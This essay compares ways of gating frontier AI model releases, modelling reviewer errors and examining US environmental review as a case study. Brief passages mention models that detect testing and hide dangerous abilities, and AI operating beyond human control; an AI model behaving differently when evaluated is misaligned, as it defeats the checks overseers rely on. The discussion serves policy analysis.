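# Veto points and permission regimes for releasing frontier AI models

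## Three ways to decide whether a model is released

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model, and for most of the technology's history only the company that built a model decided when others could use it. Governments have begun to take part in that decision, and they have three basic options. They can leave release ungated, so that a company needs no approval beforehand, though it may owe duties or face liability. They can create veto points, where an official, court or other body can stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. Or they can set up a permission regime, which makes release unlawful until a named authority approves it.

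The argument for blocking any model's release rests mainly on three severe dangers described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A model can help attackers find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. It can also help people make biological or chemical weapons by supplying facts about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The third danger is that AI systems could operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

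"Dangerous" is hard to define. A tool that finds software flaws can help an engineer patch them or a thief exploit them, and much depends on a model's safeguards and who gets access. Some analysts therefore consider marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can pass this test because each adds an acceptable amount of risk, even though together they add a great deal. Any release rule can fail by letting out a dangerous model (a miss) or by stopping one that is safe enough (a false block).

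### One launch under three rules

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to release it to the public on 1 June. In the company's own tests, the model was better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks, but new filters blocked most requests to do so. Nobody knows yet how well the filters will work against determined users.

With no gate, the company weighs the test results itself and opens access on 1 June without anyone outside the company having to act. A statute may still require the company to publish the results, victims of a later attack may sue, and officials may have an after-the-fact power, which is authority to restrict, suspend or recall a product already on the market.

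In another arrangement, the company must give 30 days' notice, and during that time any one of three bodies (a cybersecurity agency, a health agency or a court) can order it to hold the model back. If the cybersecurity agency objects on 20 May, the company can't launch the model until it satisfies the agency or gets the order overturned. If none of the three objects, whether because they are busy, understaffed or unpersuaded, the company releases the model to the public on 1 June as planned.

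Under a permission regime, the company submits an application with its test results and waits for a decision. If the licensing authority has not answered by 1 June, the company still cannot release the model. Launching anyway would break the law even if the model later proved harmless.

If officials do nothing, a model is released where the law relies on objectors but held back where the law requires a licence. An official who is sure that the model is dangerous can stop it under either design, by objecting or by refusing the licence.

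### Veto points and veto players

The idea of a veto point comes from the study of legislation. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why doctors had blocked national health insurance in Switzerland but not in France or Sweden. The figures did not fit the common view that the medical profession was too strong for governments to overrule. Sweden had the fewest doctors for its population, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959, against 940 in France and 710 in Switzerland. Well over 90 per cent of Swedish doctors belonged to the medical association. Yet they fared worst. In 1969 the government put all hospital doctors on salary and ended their right to practise privately in hospitals.

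The countries differed in the steps a law had to pass through. The Swedish executive had a secure majority in both houses of parliament, so nobody at a later step could overturn its decisions. French governments of the period lacked stable majorities, which gave doctors with friends in parliament a chance to influence laws. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum even after the executive and parliament had agreed. Immergut concluded that veto points belong to political systems, not to groups in society. The same reasoning applies to a model launch. A company, a rival or a campaign group gains a say in a launch when the rules give someone it can influence the power to stop the launch.

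A veto point is different from a veto player, a term that Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses for a person or body whose agreement is needed for any change to the status quo. Change becomes harder as veto players grow in number, as their positions move apart, and as the members of each collective player come to think more alike. The cybersecurity agency in the imagined launch sits at a veto point but is not a veto player in this sense, because the company can launch without the agency's agreement as long as the agency does not object. A licensing authority is a veto player in the full sense because the company cannot launch without its approval.

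Requiring unanimous agreement makes a model harder to release but also harder to recall, because the launch changes the status quo. If three agencies must all sign a licence before launch, the model stays in the laboratory when any one of them hesitates. After launch, the status quo is a model in public use, so if the same three agencies must all sign a recall order, one agency's hesitation keeps the model on the market.

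Veto holders also don't have to use their power for its official purpose. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) identifies the idea behind all veto player theories, which is that an actor with a veto will use it to further its own interests. A safety agency has an interest in safety, but it may also care about its budget, its minister's opinion or its relations with the industry. Capture is the steady bending of public decisions towards the interests of the regulated firms or the officials in charge.

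### Permission regimes and two kinds of permit

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI in the United States, calls a permission regime "approval regulation". Under this regime, a firm may not market a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Proposals for AI are usually based on existing regulators. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for example, uses the US agencies for aviation, drugs and nuclear power as templates.

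In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) give a stricter legal definition of a permit as an administrative agency's affirmative grant of permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The agency must draw its authority from a statute, have discretion over the grant, and be subject to judicial review. Whether a "registration", "certificate" or "licence" is a permit depends on whether it meets all these conditions, not on its name.

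Permits vary widely in how much they demand. For a specific permit, an agency studies one applicant's project, negotiates conditions and issues an order, and the activity is unlawful until it does. For a general permit, the agency examines a whole class of activity in advance, and anyone whose project fits the class may then proceed unless the agency withdraws its approval. Biber and Ruhl place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum that runs from outright exemption to outright prohibition. In a notice-of-intent system, which is near the lenient end, an operator tells the agency what it plans to do and goes ahead unless the agency moves to halt it. The 30-day rule in the imagined launch works the same way. Permit law therefore includes both veto points and permission regimes.

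Biber and Ruhl choose between general and specific permits by asking how much harm an activity can do and how much individual instances of it vary. They favour a general permit when both are low, a specific permit when both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. By this test, frontier models seem suited to specific permits, because the possible harm is large and each new model differs from the last in ways that even its developer learns only by testing.

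But the paperwork, data collection and legal fees needed for approval weigh most on small applicants and favour incumbents who have been through the process before. *Certified Safe* partly addresses this by proposing to require approval only for models trained with more than some very large amount of computing, so the regulator would see few applicants, all of them rich. It concedes that computing power may turn out to be a poor way to identify dangerous models.

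Some critics also object to permits in principle. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, writing in the 1990s, condemned the permit power as a "racket" for administrative abuse. In the longer version of their article, Biber and Ruhl (2014) grant that the power is vast and ripe for abuse, but they argue that general permits address many of Epstein's worries. In *General Permits*, the lawyers Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) accept this in theory but reply that, in practice, environmental agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general permits too. A lenient permit saves everyone work partly by reducing scrutiny.

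### Five features of any release rule

Because labels reveal so little, it helps to describe a system by five features. The table shows how they usually fall under each design.

| Feature | Ungated release | Veto points | Permission regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | The company | The company, unless an objector steps in | A named authority |
| How many must agree | Nobody outside the company | Nobody, but one objection can stop the release | Every authority whose approval the law demands |
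| What silence means | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release stays blocked |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Whoever complains of harm | Usually the objector | The company |
| When the decision comes | After release, if ever | Usually before release | Before release |

The decision-maker can be a government department, a minister, a court or an independent verifier. An independent verifier is a private body that the government licenses or accepts to check a developer's safety claims.

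The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most products because the evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in testing. A company that must prove safety will therefore often fail, and so will an agency that must prove danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing expectation that developers justify their deployment decisions, for instance through a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model.

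*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to make AI agents obey the law, which raises the same choice of timing. Lawmakers can require certification before deployment or rely on lawsuits and penalties afterwards. Penalties work badly where violations are hard to detect or the company cannot pay for the damage, but requiring full approval in every case may be too onerous. Those who made the proposal expect a mixture of the two to work best.

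Nearly all real systems mix these approaches. The US drug law of 1938 resembled a permission regime in requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But, as *Certified Safe* recounts, a company could sell the drug if the regulator did not refuse it within 60 days. Today's US aviation and drug regulators combine prior approval with heavy monitoring afterwards. The European Union requires no prior approval for frontier models but gives authorities power to restrict them, and China requires registration before a public launch.

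### The stages of a model's life

"Release" covers several steps, and a government can require permission for any of them. The first is training, in which tens of thousands of specialised chips or more process enormous quantities of data over weeks or months to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorise training in advance, after seeing the company's security measures and its estimates of how capable the model will become. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. A model that passed would receive a document stating the conditions of its lawful use.

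The next step is usually internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can be more powerful than the public one. Employees may use "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and a company may let a model change its code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models never leave this stage, while others pass through it before release. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their public release. A check that applies only at public release comes too late to affect this internal use.

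Many companies then give a limited group of partners access to the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this practice because the developer still hosts every copy and can update or shut down the model with little disruption. An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months in 2019. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI and outside partners used the time between releases to study possible harms.

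Public access opens the model to customers through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests, while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. Solaiman places these arrangements on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

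Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights for download. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and retrain it, and its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misuse, but Bengio and colleagues see no way to withdraw copies that people have already stored. Accidental release or theft can have the same result. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

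Open weights are also a concern for more capable models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. It also reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

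*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, since the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are public. A national authority can fine the developer and order local sites to take the files down, but it cannot remove a copy from a private disk abroad. If an agency in the imagined launch misses its 30-day window and finds the danger on day 31, it can still take a hosted model offline if the law allows recall, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

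## How the number of reviewers and the meaning of silence change the errors

A release rule determines how reviewers' mistakes add up. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the basic theory for choosing investment projects in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy, approval from any one unit is enough. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also stops more good ones.

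Both arrangements have counterparts in AI. A law that requires five agencies to sign a licence creates a hierarchy. So does a law that lets any of five agencies object, provided that all five review the model. A polyarchy would arise if a developer needed a certificate from only one of five independent verifiers and could take a refused model to the next.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added the cases in between. A committee of n members accepts a project if at least k of them approve it. The members want the same thing and are equally skilled, but each one reports only yes or no, because sharing everything they know would take too much effort. The model describes each member by the chance of approving a good project and the smaller chance of approving a bad one.

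### Five reviewers under different rules

The same theory applies to objections. Let d be the chance that a reviewer blocks a dangerous model and f the chance that the reviewer blocks a safe one. Suppose n reviewers judge independently and any one of them can block a release by objecting. A model is released only if none of them objects, so the chance of release is (1 − d)ⁿ for a dangerous model and (1 − f)ⁿ for a safe one.

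If blocking a model takes m objections, the model is released whenever fewer than m of the n reviewers object. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is the sum of C(n, j) × dʲ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from 0 to m − 1, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j objectors out of n reviewers. Replacing d with f gives the chance of releasing a safe model.

The table uses d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, which are invented figures for a fairly good reviewer.

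| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 0.24% | 59% |
| Two of five | 3.1% | 92% |
| Three of five | 16% | 99% |
| All five | 83% | Over 99.9% |

The two-of-five rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it requires four more reviews. Letting any one of the five block a release almost eliminates misses but stops 41% of safe models. In the polyarchy (bottom row), a developer can try five verifiers until one approves, so 83% of dangerous models reach the public even though each verifier catches 70% of them.

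Whether a stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much more harm a miss does than a false block. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, so 10,000 submissions include 100 dangerous models and 9,900 safe ones. Compared with a single reviewer, the any-of-five rule prevents about 30 misses and adds about 3,060 false blocks, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 103 times as much harm as a false block. Compared with the two-of-five rule, it prevents about three misses and adds about 3,250 false blocks, which raises the break-even ratio to about 1,150.

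That ratio is so high because the two rules differ only when exactly one reviewer objects. An objection is seven times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, but each of the four clearances is three times as likely for a safe model. Together, one objection and four clearances are about 12 times as likely for a safe model, which lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.09%. A legislature could reasonably decide that this risk is still too high for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but that decision would be hard to defend for a model whose worst likely effect is a wave of fraud.

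On the same figures, extra vetoes quickly lose their value. If any reviewer can block a release, adding a second is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 42 times as bad as a false block. The ratio must be at least 127 for a third reviewer, 382 for a fourth and 1,146 for a fifth, before counting the cost of the reviews.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that when a committee grows, the best number of required approvals also grows, but by less than the number of new members, unless the best rule was already to require only one approval or all of them. Legislators who give each new agency a veto add one required approval per agency. The theory also supports requiring more approvals when the projects on offer are worse.

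The order of reviews affects how many are needed and how long they take. In a hierarchy, each level sees only what the level below has approved, so in the example a dangerous model gets about 1.4 reviews on average and a safe one about 4.1. A committee always carries out five, but its members work at the same time, while each level of a hierarchy waits for the one below it. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that committees lose the least time and hierarchies the most.

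### When reviewers share a blind spot

The low miss rates in the table depend on reviewers making independent mistakes. Five agencies can all overlook the same danger if they read the same test report from the developer, or if they run their own tests but the model detects that it is being tested and behaves safely.

Suppose the five reviewers share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. Any-of-five then misses about 15% of dangerous models (half of 30% plus half of 0.24%), some 60 times the rate under full independence. Two-of-five misses about 17%. Any-of-five therefore loses nearly all of its advantage in catching dangerous models, yet it still releases only 75% of safe models, against 91% under two-of-five.

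Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this. With a hundred reviewers, the any-objector rule would still miss 15% of dangerous models, and the share of safe models released would fall to about 45%. Sah and Stiglitz show that a large enough committee with a suitable threshold makes almost no errors, but only if its members err independently. An agency that runs different tests, or has access to the model's weights when the others do not, helps much more than another reviewer reading the same file.

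Reviewers may also take less care when they know that others will check. If each of the five caught only 40% of dangerous models instead of 70%, any-of-five would miss 7.8% of them, even with fully independent judgements. Sah and Stiglitz partly address this problem by showing that a member who approves more than half of good projects and fewer than half of bad ones serves the committee best by following the evidence, whatever the other members do. But the only alternative they consider is voting against the evidence, so their result doesn't cover an official who approves everything because four colleagues will also review it.

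### What happens when nobody looks

In the examples so far, every reviewer has examined every model. Real agencies have backlogs, staff shortages and other priorities, so they may not review every model, and it matters whether their silence counts as approval or refusal. For example, a single reviewer with the same skill as before might examine only 60% of models, chosen without regard to danger.

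If silence releases a model, the reviewer stops a dangerous one only by examining it and objecting, which happens 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7). The other 58% of dangerous models are released, along with 94% of safe ones. If silence blocks a model, it is released only when the reviewer examines and approves it, which happens for 18% of dangerous models and 54% of safe ones. The reviewer is equally accurate under both rules, so the whole difference comes from the 40% of models that nobody examines.

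Nobody has information about the unexamined models, so the choice of default depends only on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a miss (releasing a dangerous model) is than a false block (blocking a safe one). If 1% of models are dangerous, there are 99 safe ones for each dangerous one, so blocking is the better default when a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false block.

The case for treating silence as approval is stronger if the reviewer can tell which models deserve attention. Suppose an agency reviews 90% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, because the dangerous ones tend to be larger or have worrying test results. If silence means approval, 37% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones are released. If silence means refusal, the figures are 27% and 45%. Treating silence as refusal therefore blocks another 10 percentage points of dangerous models and another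 50 points of safe ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is about 500 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

The default matters even more when several agencies review a model. Suppose five reviewers each look 60% of the time, independently of one another and without triage. If any of them can block a model by objecting and silence counts as approval, 6.6% of dangerous models and 73% of safe ones are released. If all five must sign and silence blocks release, almost no dangerous models are released, but only 4.6% of safe ones are, because each reviewer approves only 54% of safe models.

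A blocked model often waits until somebody reads the file, so many of these false blocks are only delays. That makes the case for blocking a release when reviewers don't respond stronger for open weights, which nobody can recall after release, than for hosted models.

The default also affects whether companies want the agency to be well funded. Suppose budget cuts reduce the single reviewer's attention from 60% to 30%. Where silence releases, misses rise from 58% to 79%, so a company that wants to avoid scrutiny benefits from the cuts. Where silence blocks, safe releases fall from 54% to 27%, so the same company has a strong interest in a well-staffed agency. It may even offer to pay for the staff, which would ease the shortage but make regulatory capture easier.

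### What companies choose to submit

The calculations also treated the share of dangerous models as fixed, but it can change because companies consider the reviewer when deciding what to submit. If a strict review discourages weak applications and the dangerous share falls from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even ratio between any-of-five and a single reviewer doubles to about 207. If developers instead leave the checking to the government and the share rises to 5%, the ratio drops to about 20.

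*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this behaviour as a game. A firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run up to two experiments with public results, and then either submit the product or withdraw it. Experiments and submissions both cost money. The regulator wants higher quality than the firm does, and can only accept or reject the product.

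Firms with the best private information and early results tend to submit first. Others withdraw or keep testing, hoping for a better record. The regulator can discourage the worst products, but it cannot reliably separate those just below its standard from those just above. So even a rational regulator approves some products below its standard and rejects some above it.

How these errors vary with firm size depends on how long development takes. When development is short, the regulator wrongly approves more products from firms that can test cheaply, which are usually large and experienced. When development is long, wrong approvals are more likely for firms with high testing costs. A small firm that has kept paying for tests looks confident, so the regulator trusts it more, sometimes wrongly.

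Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Their signs of a bad approval were serious label changes after approval, withdrawals from foreign markets and failures to enter those markets. Among larger firms with long development times, more experience was associated with fewer signs of error, as predicted. The evidence for the opposite pattern after short development times was mixed. These signs are indirect, since a company may stay out of a foreign market for commercial reasons.

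Their theory also suggests that high application costs may not improve safety. When applying is costly, the regulator treats applications as a sign of quality and approves more of them, including more bad ones. Raising the quality standard and making applications cheaper would reduce misses. For AI, this suggests having developers spend money on informative tests while keeping the paperwork light.

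### Who pays for the evidence

Testing takes time and money, and someone has to decide when there is enough evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and profits from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. All results are public. The firm keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough to win approval or so weak that more testing isn't worth the cost.

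They compare three arrangements, which they match to successive stages of US drug regulation:

- The firm makes one take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops testing as soon as the evaluator would barely prefer yes to no.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. Because the firm pays, the evaluator asks for a lot, and the firm gives up sooner on products that look weak.
- The evaluator announces a standard before research begins and sticks to it. The best such standard is lower than the one it would otherwise demand, because a reachable target keeps the firm testing.

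Misses are most common when the firm controls the request and least common when the evaluator can keep asking for more. False blocks follow the opposite order. An announced standard falls between the two on both errors, and the firm and the evaluator are both at least as well off under it as under open-ended demands.

If research were free and delay harmless, an announced standard would remove both errors. But when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that leaving control with the firm produces the greatest total benefit. The evaluator doesn't pay for the tests it demands and doesn't count the firm's gain from approval, so it demands too much testing, and firms abandon products that would have turned out well.

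This is a serious argument for ungated release, but it applies poorly to the worst AI risks. Even when the firm is in control, someone who bears the risk can still refuse the product, as a doctor or patient can refuse a drug. But the victims of a cyberattack had no chance to refuse the model that helped the attacker. The theory also defines total benefit as the firm's payoff plus the evaluator's, so it includes harm to bystanders only if the evaluator counts it. In the theory, the firm cannot hide bad results, but an AI developer without disclosure duties may be able to. The case for announcing the standard in advance is less vulnerable to these objections, since it rests mainly on the developer paying for tests that the regulator wants.

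### Many developers who can release, many officials who can refuse

Developers can form a polyarchy without a law creating one. Suppose five companies have each built a model with the same dangerous capability, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 83%, even if none of them is greedy or careless.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names this problem the unilateralist's curse. It shows that when several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on personal judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best. Releasing open weights fits this description closely, because one developer's release makes the capability available to everyone. The paper proposes a principle of conformity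 that would discourage agents from acting alone.

The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Also, if a release would do good but most developers are too timid to make it, it is more likely to happen when five developers can each act independently than when only one can. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for joint control of a few irreversible releases than for deferring to the majority in general. A national licence can provide that control only over the developers it covers.

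Giving too many people a right to refuse causes the opposite problem, even if none of them ever misjudges a risk. Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* describes a resource with too many owners, each of whom can stop the others from using it. If they fail to cooperate, nobody can use it.

Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, turned the idea into a formula with the example of a village car park. To park, drivers need a green permit from one person and a red permit from another. Each seller sets a price to maximise their own income and ignores the customers the other seller loses when that price rises. Let demand be P = a − bQ, where P is the total price and Q the number of cars. If parking were free, a/b cars would come. A single owner would charge a/2 and admit half that number. Two separate sellers each charge a/3, so drivers pay 2a/3 and a third as many cars come as when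 parking is free.

With n sellers, the number of cars is (a/b)/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. Five sellers reduce it to a sixth of what it would be if parking were free, and together they earn only 56% of what a single owner would.

Agencies seldom sell permits for profit, but each can demand its own tests, documents or waiting period without considering what the others have already asked for. Buchanan and Yoon believe this logic explains much of the waste in modern regulation. The argument assumes that the permit holders can't agree among themselves, because two sellers who set one joint price would behave like a single owner. It also leaves out any benefit of refusal. That is reasonable for a half-empty car park, where turning a car away protects nobody, but keeping a dangerous model off the market may protect many people.

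### When liability can replace review

A government can avoid these problems of review by letting companies release models freely and holding them liable for any harm. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and prior regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

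Liability works best when the company understands the risk better than the regulator, has enough money to pay damages and expects its victims to sue. The more these conditions fail, the stronger the case for prior control. Liability is also often cheaper, since courts act only after something goes wrong.

Suppose a release could cause $100 billion of damage. The developer has $20 billion, and victims have an even chance of proving that its model was responsible. If the disaster happens, the developer can expect to pay $10 billion, so it has reason to weigh the danger at a tenth of its true size. A regulator who knows less than the developer may still make the better decision, because it can count the other $90 billion.

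Shavell's criteria support using both liability and regulation for frontier AI. Developers usually know their models best, which favours liability, and rich developers can pay for limited, traceable harms, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's records. Regulation is better suited to an epidemic or a collapse of the power grid, because the damages could bankrupt any company and investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used. Shavell expected a mixture to work best in many fields.

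## US environmental review: no licence, many possible objectors

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970, makes US federal agencies study the environmental effects of their actions before they act. It covers the government's own projects, such as logging in national forests, and private projects that need federal money, federal land or a federal permit. The Act requires only this study, so an agency that learns a road will destroy a wetland may still approve the road if it has properly examined the damage and the alternatives. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to rewrite NEPA, includes a clause stating that the procedure mandates no particular outcome.

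Opponents have used the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) for five decades to stop or delay projects. They can do this because courts have been able to cancel an approval when the environmental study behind it was inadequate. Other laws also let agencies block projects. A developer who wants to fill a wetland, for instance, needs a Clean Water Act permit, which the agency in charge can refuse.

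### From proposal to lawsuit

An agency first decides how much study a project needs. Many routine actions fall under a categorical exclusion, a standing judgement that actions of that type rarely do significant harm. Applying an exclusion takes days or weeks, according to the environmental group CATF (2026). If the agency is unsure about the effects, it writes an environmental assessment, and the law allows one year for this. If it expects significant effects, it must write a full environmental impact statement within two years, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex.

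An agency begins a full environmental impact statement by issuing a public notice and inviting suggestions about what to study. It then publishes a draft, takes comments for at least 45 days, issues a final version, waits 30 days and announces its decision (House Committee on Natural Resources, 2025).

Opponents can then sue. The judge decides only whether the agency properly considered what the law told it to consider, not whether the project is a good idea (Waters, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, 2026). Until December 2026, a judge who found a serious flaw could send the study back for more work (remand), cancel the approval (vacatur) or order the project to stop (an injunction). *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) describes vacatur as the ordinary remedy and injunctions as less common.

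The courts, rather than Congress, created this veto point. Legislators never mentioned judicial review of environmental studies in their debates, according to Bennon and Wilson (2023) in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*. The most important case was Calvert Cliffs in 1971, in which a federal appeals court ruled that judges should check closely whether agencies had followed the procedure but leave the final judgement about a project to the agency.

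A developer who needs a federal permit cannot build without one, so a project is blocked for as long as the agency does not respond. After approval, the project goes ahead unless somebody sues. Many groups can sue, but unlike the reviewers in the any-of-five rule, they can block a project only by persuading a judge.

### How long the reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, measured how long 1,903 full environmental impact statements took from the first public notice to the final statement (*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)*, 2025). The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, and the share finished within two years rose from 24% to 41%. But 15 of the 1,903 took between 13 and 14 years.

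The Council left out statements that it knew agencies had withdrawn or cancelled, so the figures exclude projects that developers gave up on, even after eight years of review. But it could not subtract pauses, including those caused by developers or Congress. The figures therefore show how long completed reviews lasted, but not how much of that time was due to NEPA.

### How often opponents sue and how often they win

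How common NEPA lawsuits appear depends on which agency actions are counted. Agencies take more than 100,000 actions a year that are subject to NEPA, and federal courts hear 100 to 150 cases, or roughly one per thousand actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025). But about 95% of reviews are categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% are full environmental impact statements, so the average is a poor guide to how likely a motorway or power line is to face a lawsuit.

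Bennon and Wilson studied only large projects. They searched legal databases for suits against 355 transport and energy projects whose final environmental impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. Opponents had challenged 100 of them (28%) in court, and 89 of those faced a NEPA claim. By autumn 2022, 47% of the projects were in operation, 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning and 14% had been cancelled.

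| Type of project | Number | Share that faced a lawsuit | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Power transmission | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

US environmental review exposes solar farms and light rail to more lawsuits than highways. Bennon and Wilson explain that the people who sue usually care about local effects, and the court considers only the claims they bring. Nobody in court is responsible for weighing damage to desert habitat against lower carbon emissions. The samples behind this comparison are small, and *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* reports a different ranking, with suits against nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects.

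Projects that faced a suit were also more likely to be cancelled. That doesn't prove that the suits caused the cancellations, since an unpopular or badly planned project may attract lawsuits and fail for the same reasons.

*Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a 2024 study by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit such lawsuits, examined 387 cases that reached the appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. Non-governmental organisations brought 72% of the challenges. Ten organisations brought 35% of those and won 26% of the time. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal.

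Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, called the choice of cases a fatal weakness. Most suits start in district courts, and the sample left out those that ended there, so the 4.2-year figure describes the most persistently litigated disputes. The Institute answered with *The Procedural Hangover* (2025), which covers more than 1,400 cases, including those in district courts. In this set, the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and judges found a flaw and ordered a remedy in 26% of rulings. In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), Legal Planet called the second study better but objected that its recommendations ignore its stated limitations.

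A lawsuit does not necessarily delay a project, since work can often continue while the case is pending unless a judge halts it. In survey returns from 2001 to 2013, cited by Bennon and Wilson, agencies reported an average of 115 lawsuits and 32 injunctions a year. A high win rate for agencies means that judges found their studies adequate, but an adequate study can describe a very harmful project, so the win rate does not show that the suits were blocking harmless ones.

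### One project from approval to fire

In 2012, for example, the US Forest Service finished planning the Smokey Project, which would thin trees and reduce wildfire fuel on about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California. It had written an environmental assessment and concluded that the work would have no significant impact, so it did not prepare a full environmental impact statement.

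In September 2013 Conservation Congress, an environmental group based in Montana, sued the Forest Service, arguing that it had not done enough to protect the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 the district court agreed that the agency had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and it stopped the project. The agency supplied more analysis, and the court lifted its order in March 2018. The group appealed and lost in June 2019. The August Complex fire burned the whole project area in 2020, before the work had begun in earnest.

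The Breakthrough Institute uses this case to argue that a suit on behalf of the owl probably harmed the owl. The dates support a weaker conclusion. The court's order was in force for 13 months of a case that lasted almost six years, and the fire came more than a year after the case ended, so the order accounts for only part of the lost time. The Institute also concedes that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have mattered in a fire of over a million acres. And the study had a gap, which the agency filled only because someone sued. The case clearly shows that the judges considered the quality of a document, and that the risk of waiting for a better one was not part of the question before them.

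### The threat of a lawsuit

Many critics of NEPA believe that fear of lawsuits causes more delay than the lawsuits themselves. Fear could plausibly cause delay because judges defer to an agency on matters it has studied but much less on those it has left out. Opponents therefore look for missing topics, and agencies protect themselves by studying everything, a practice known as litigation-proofing.

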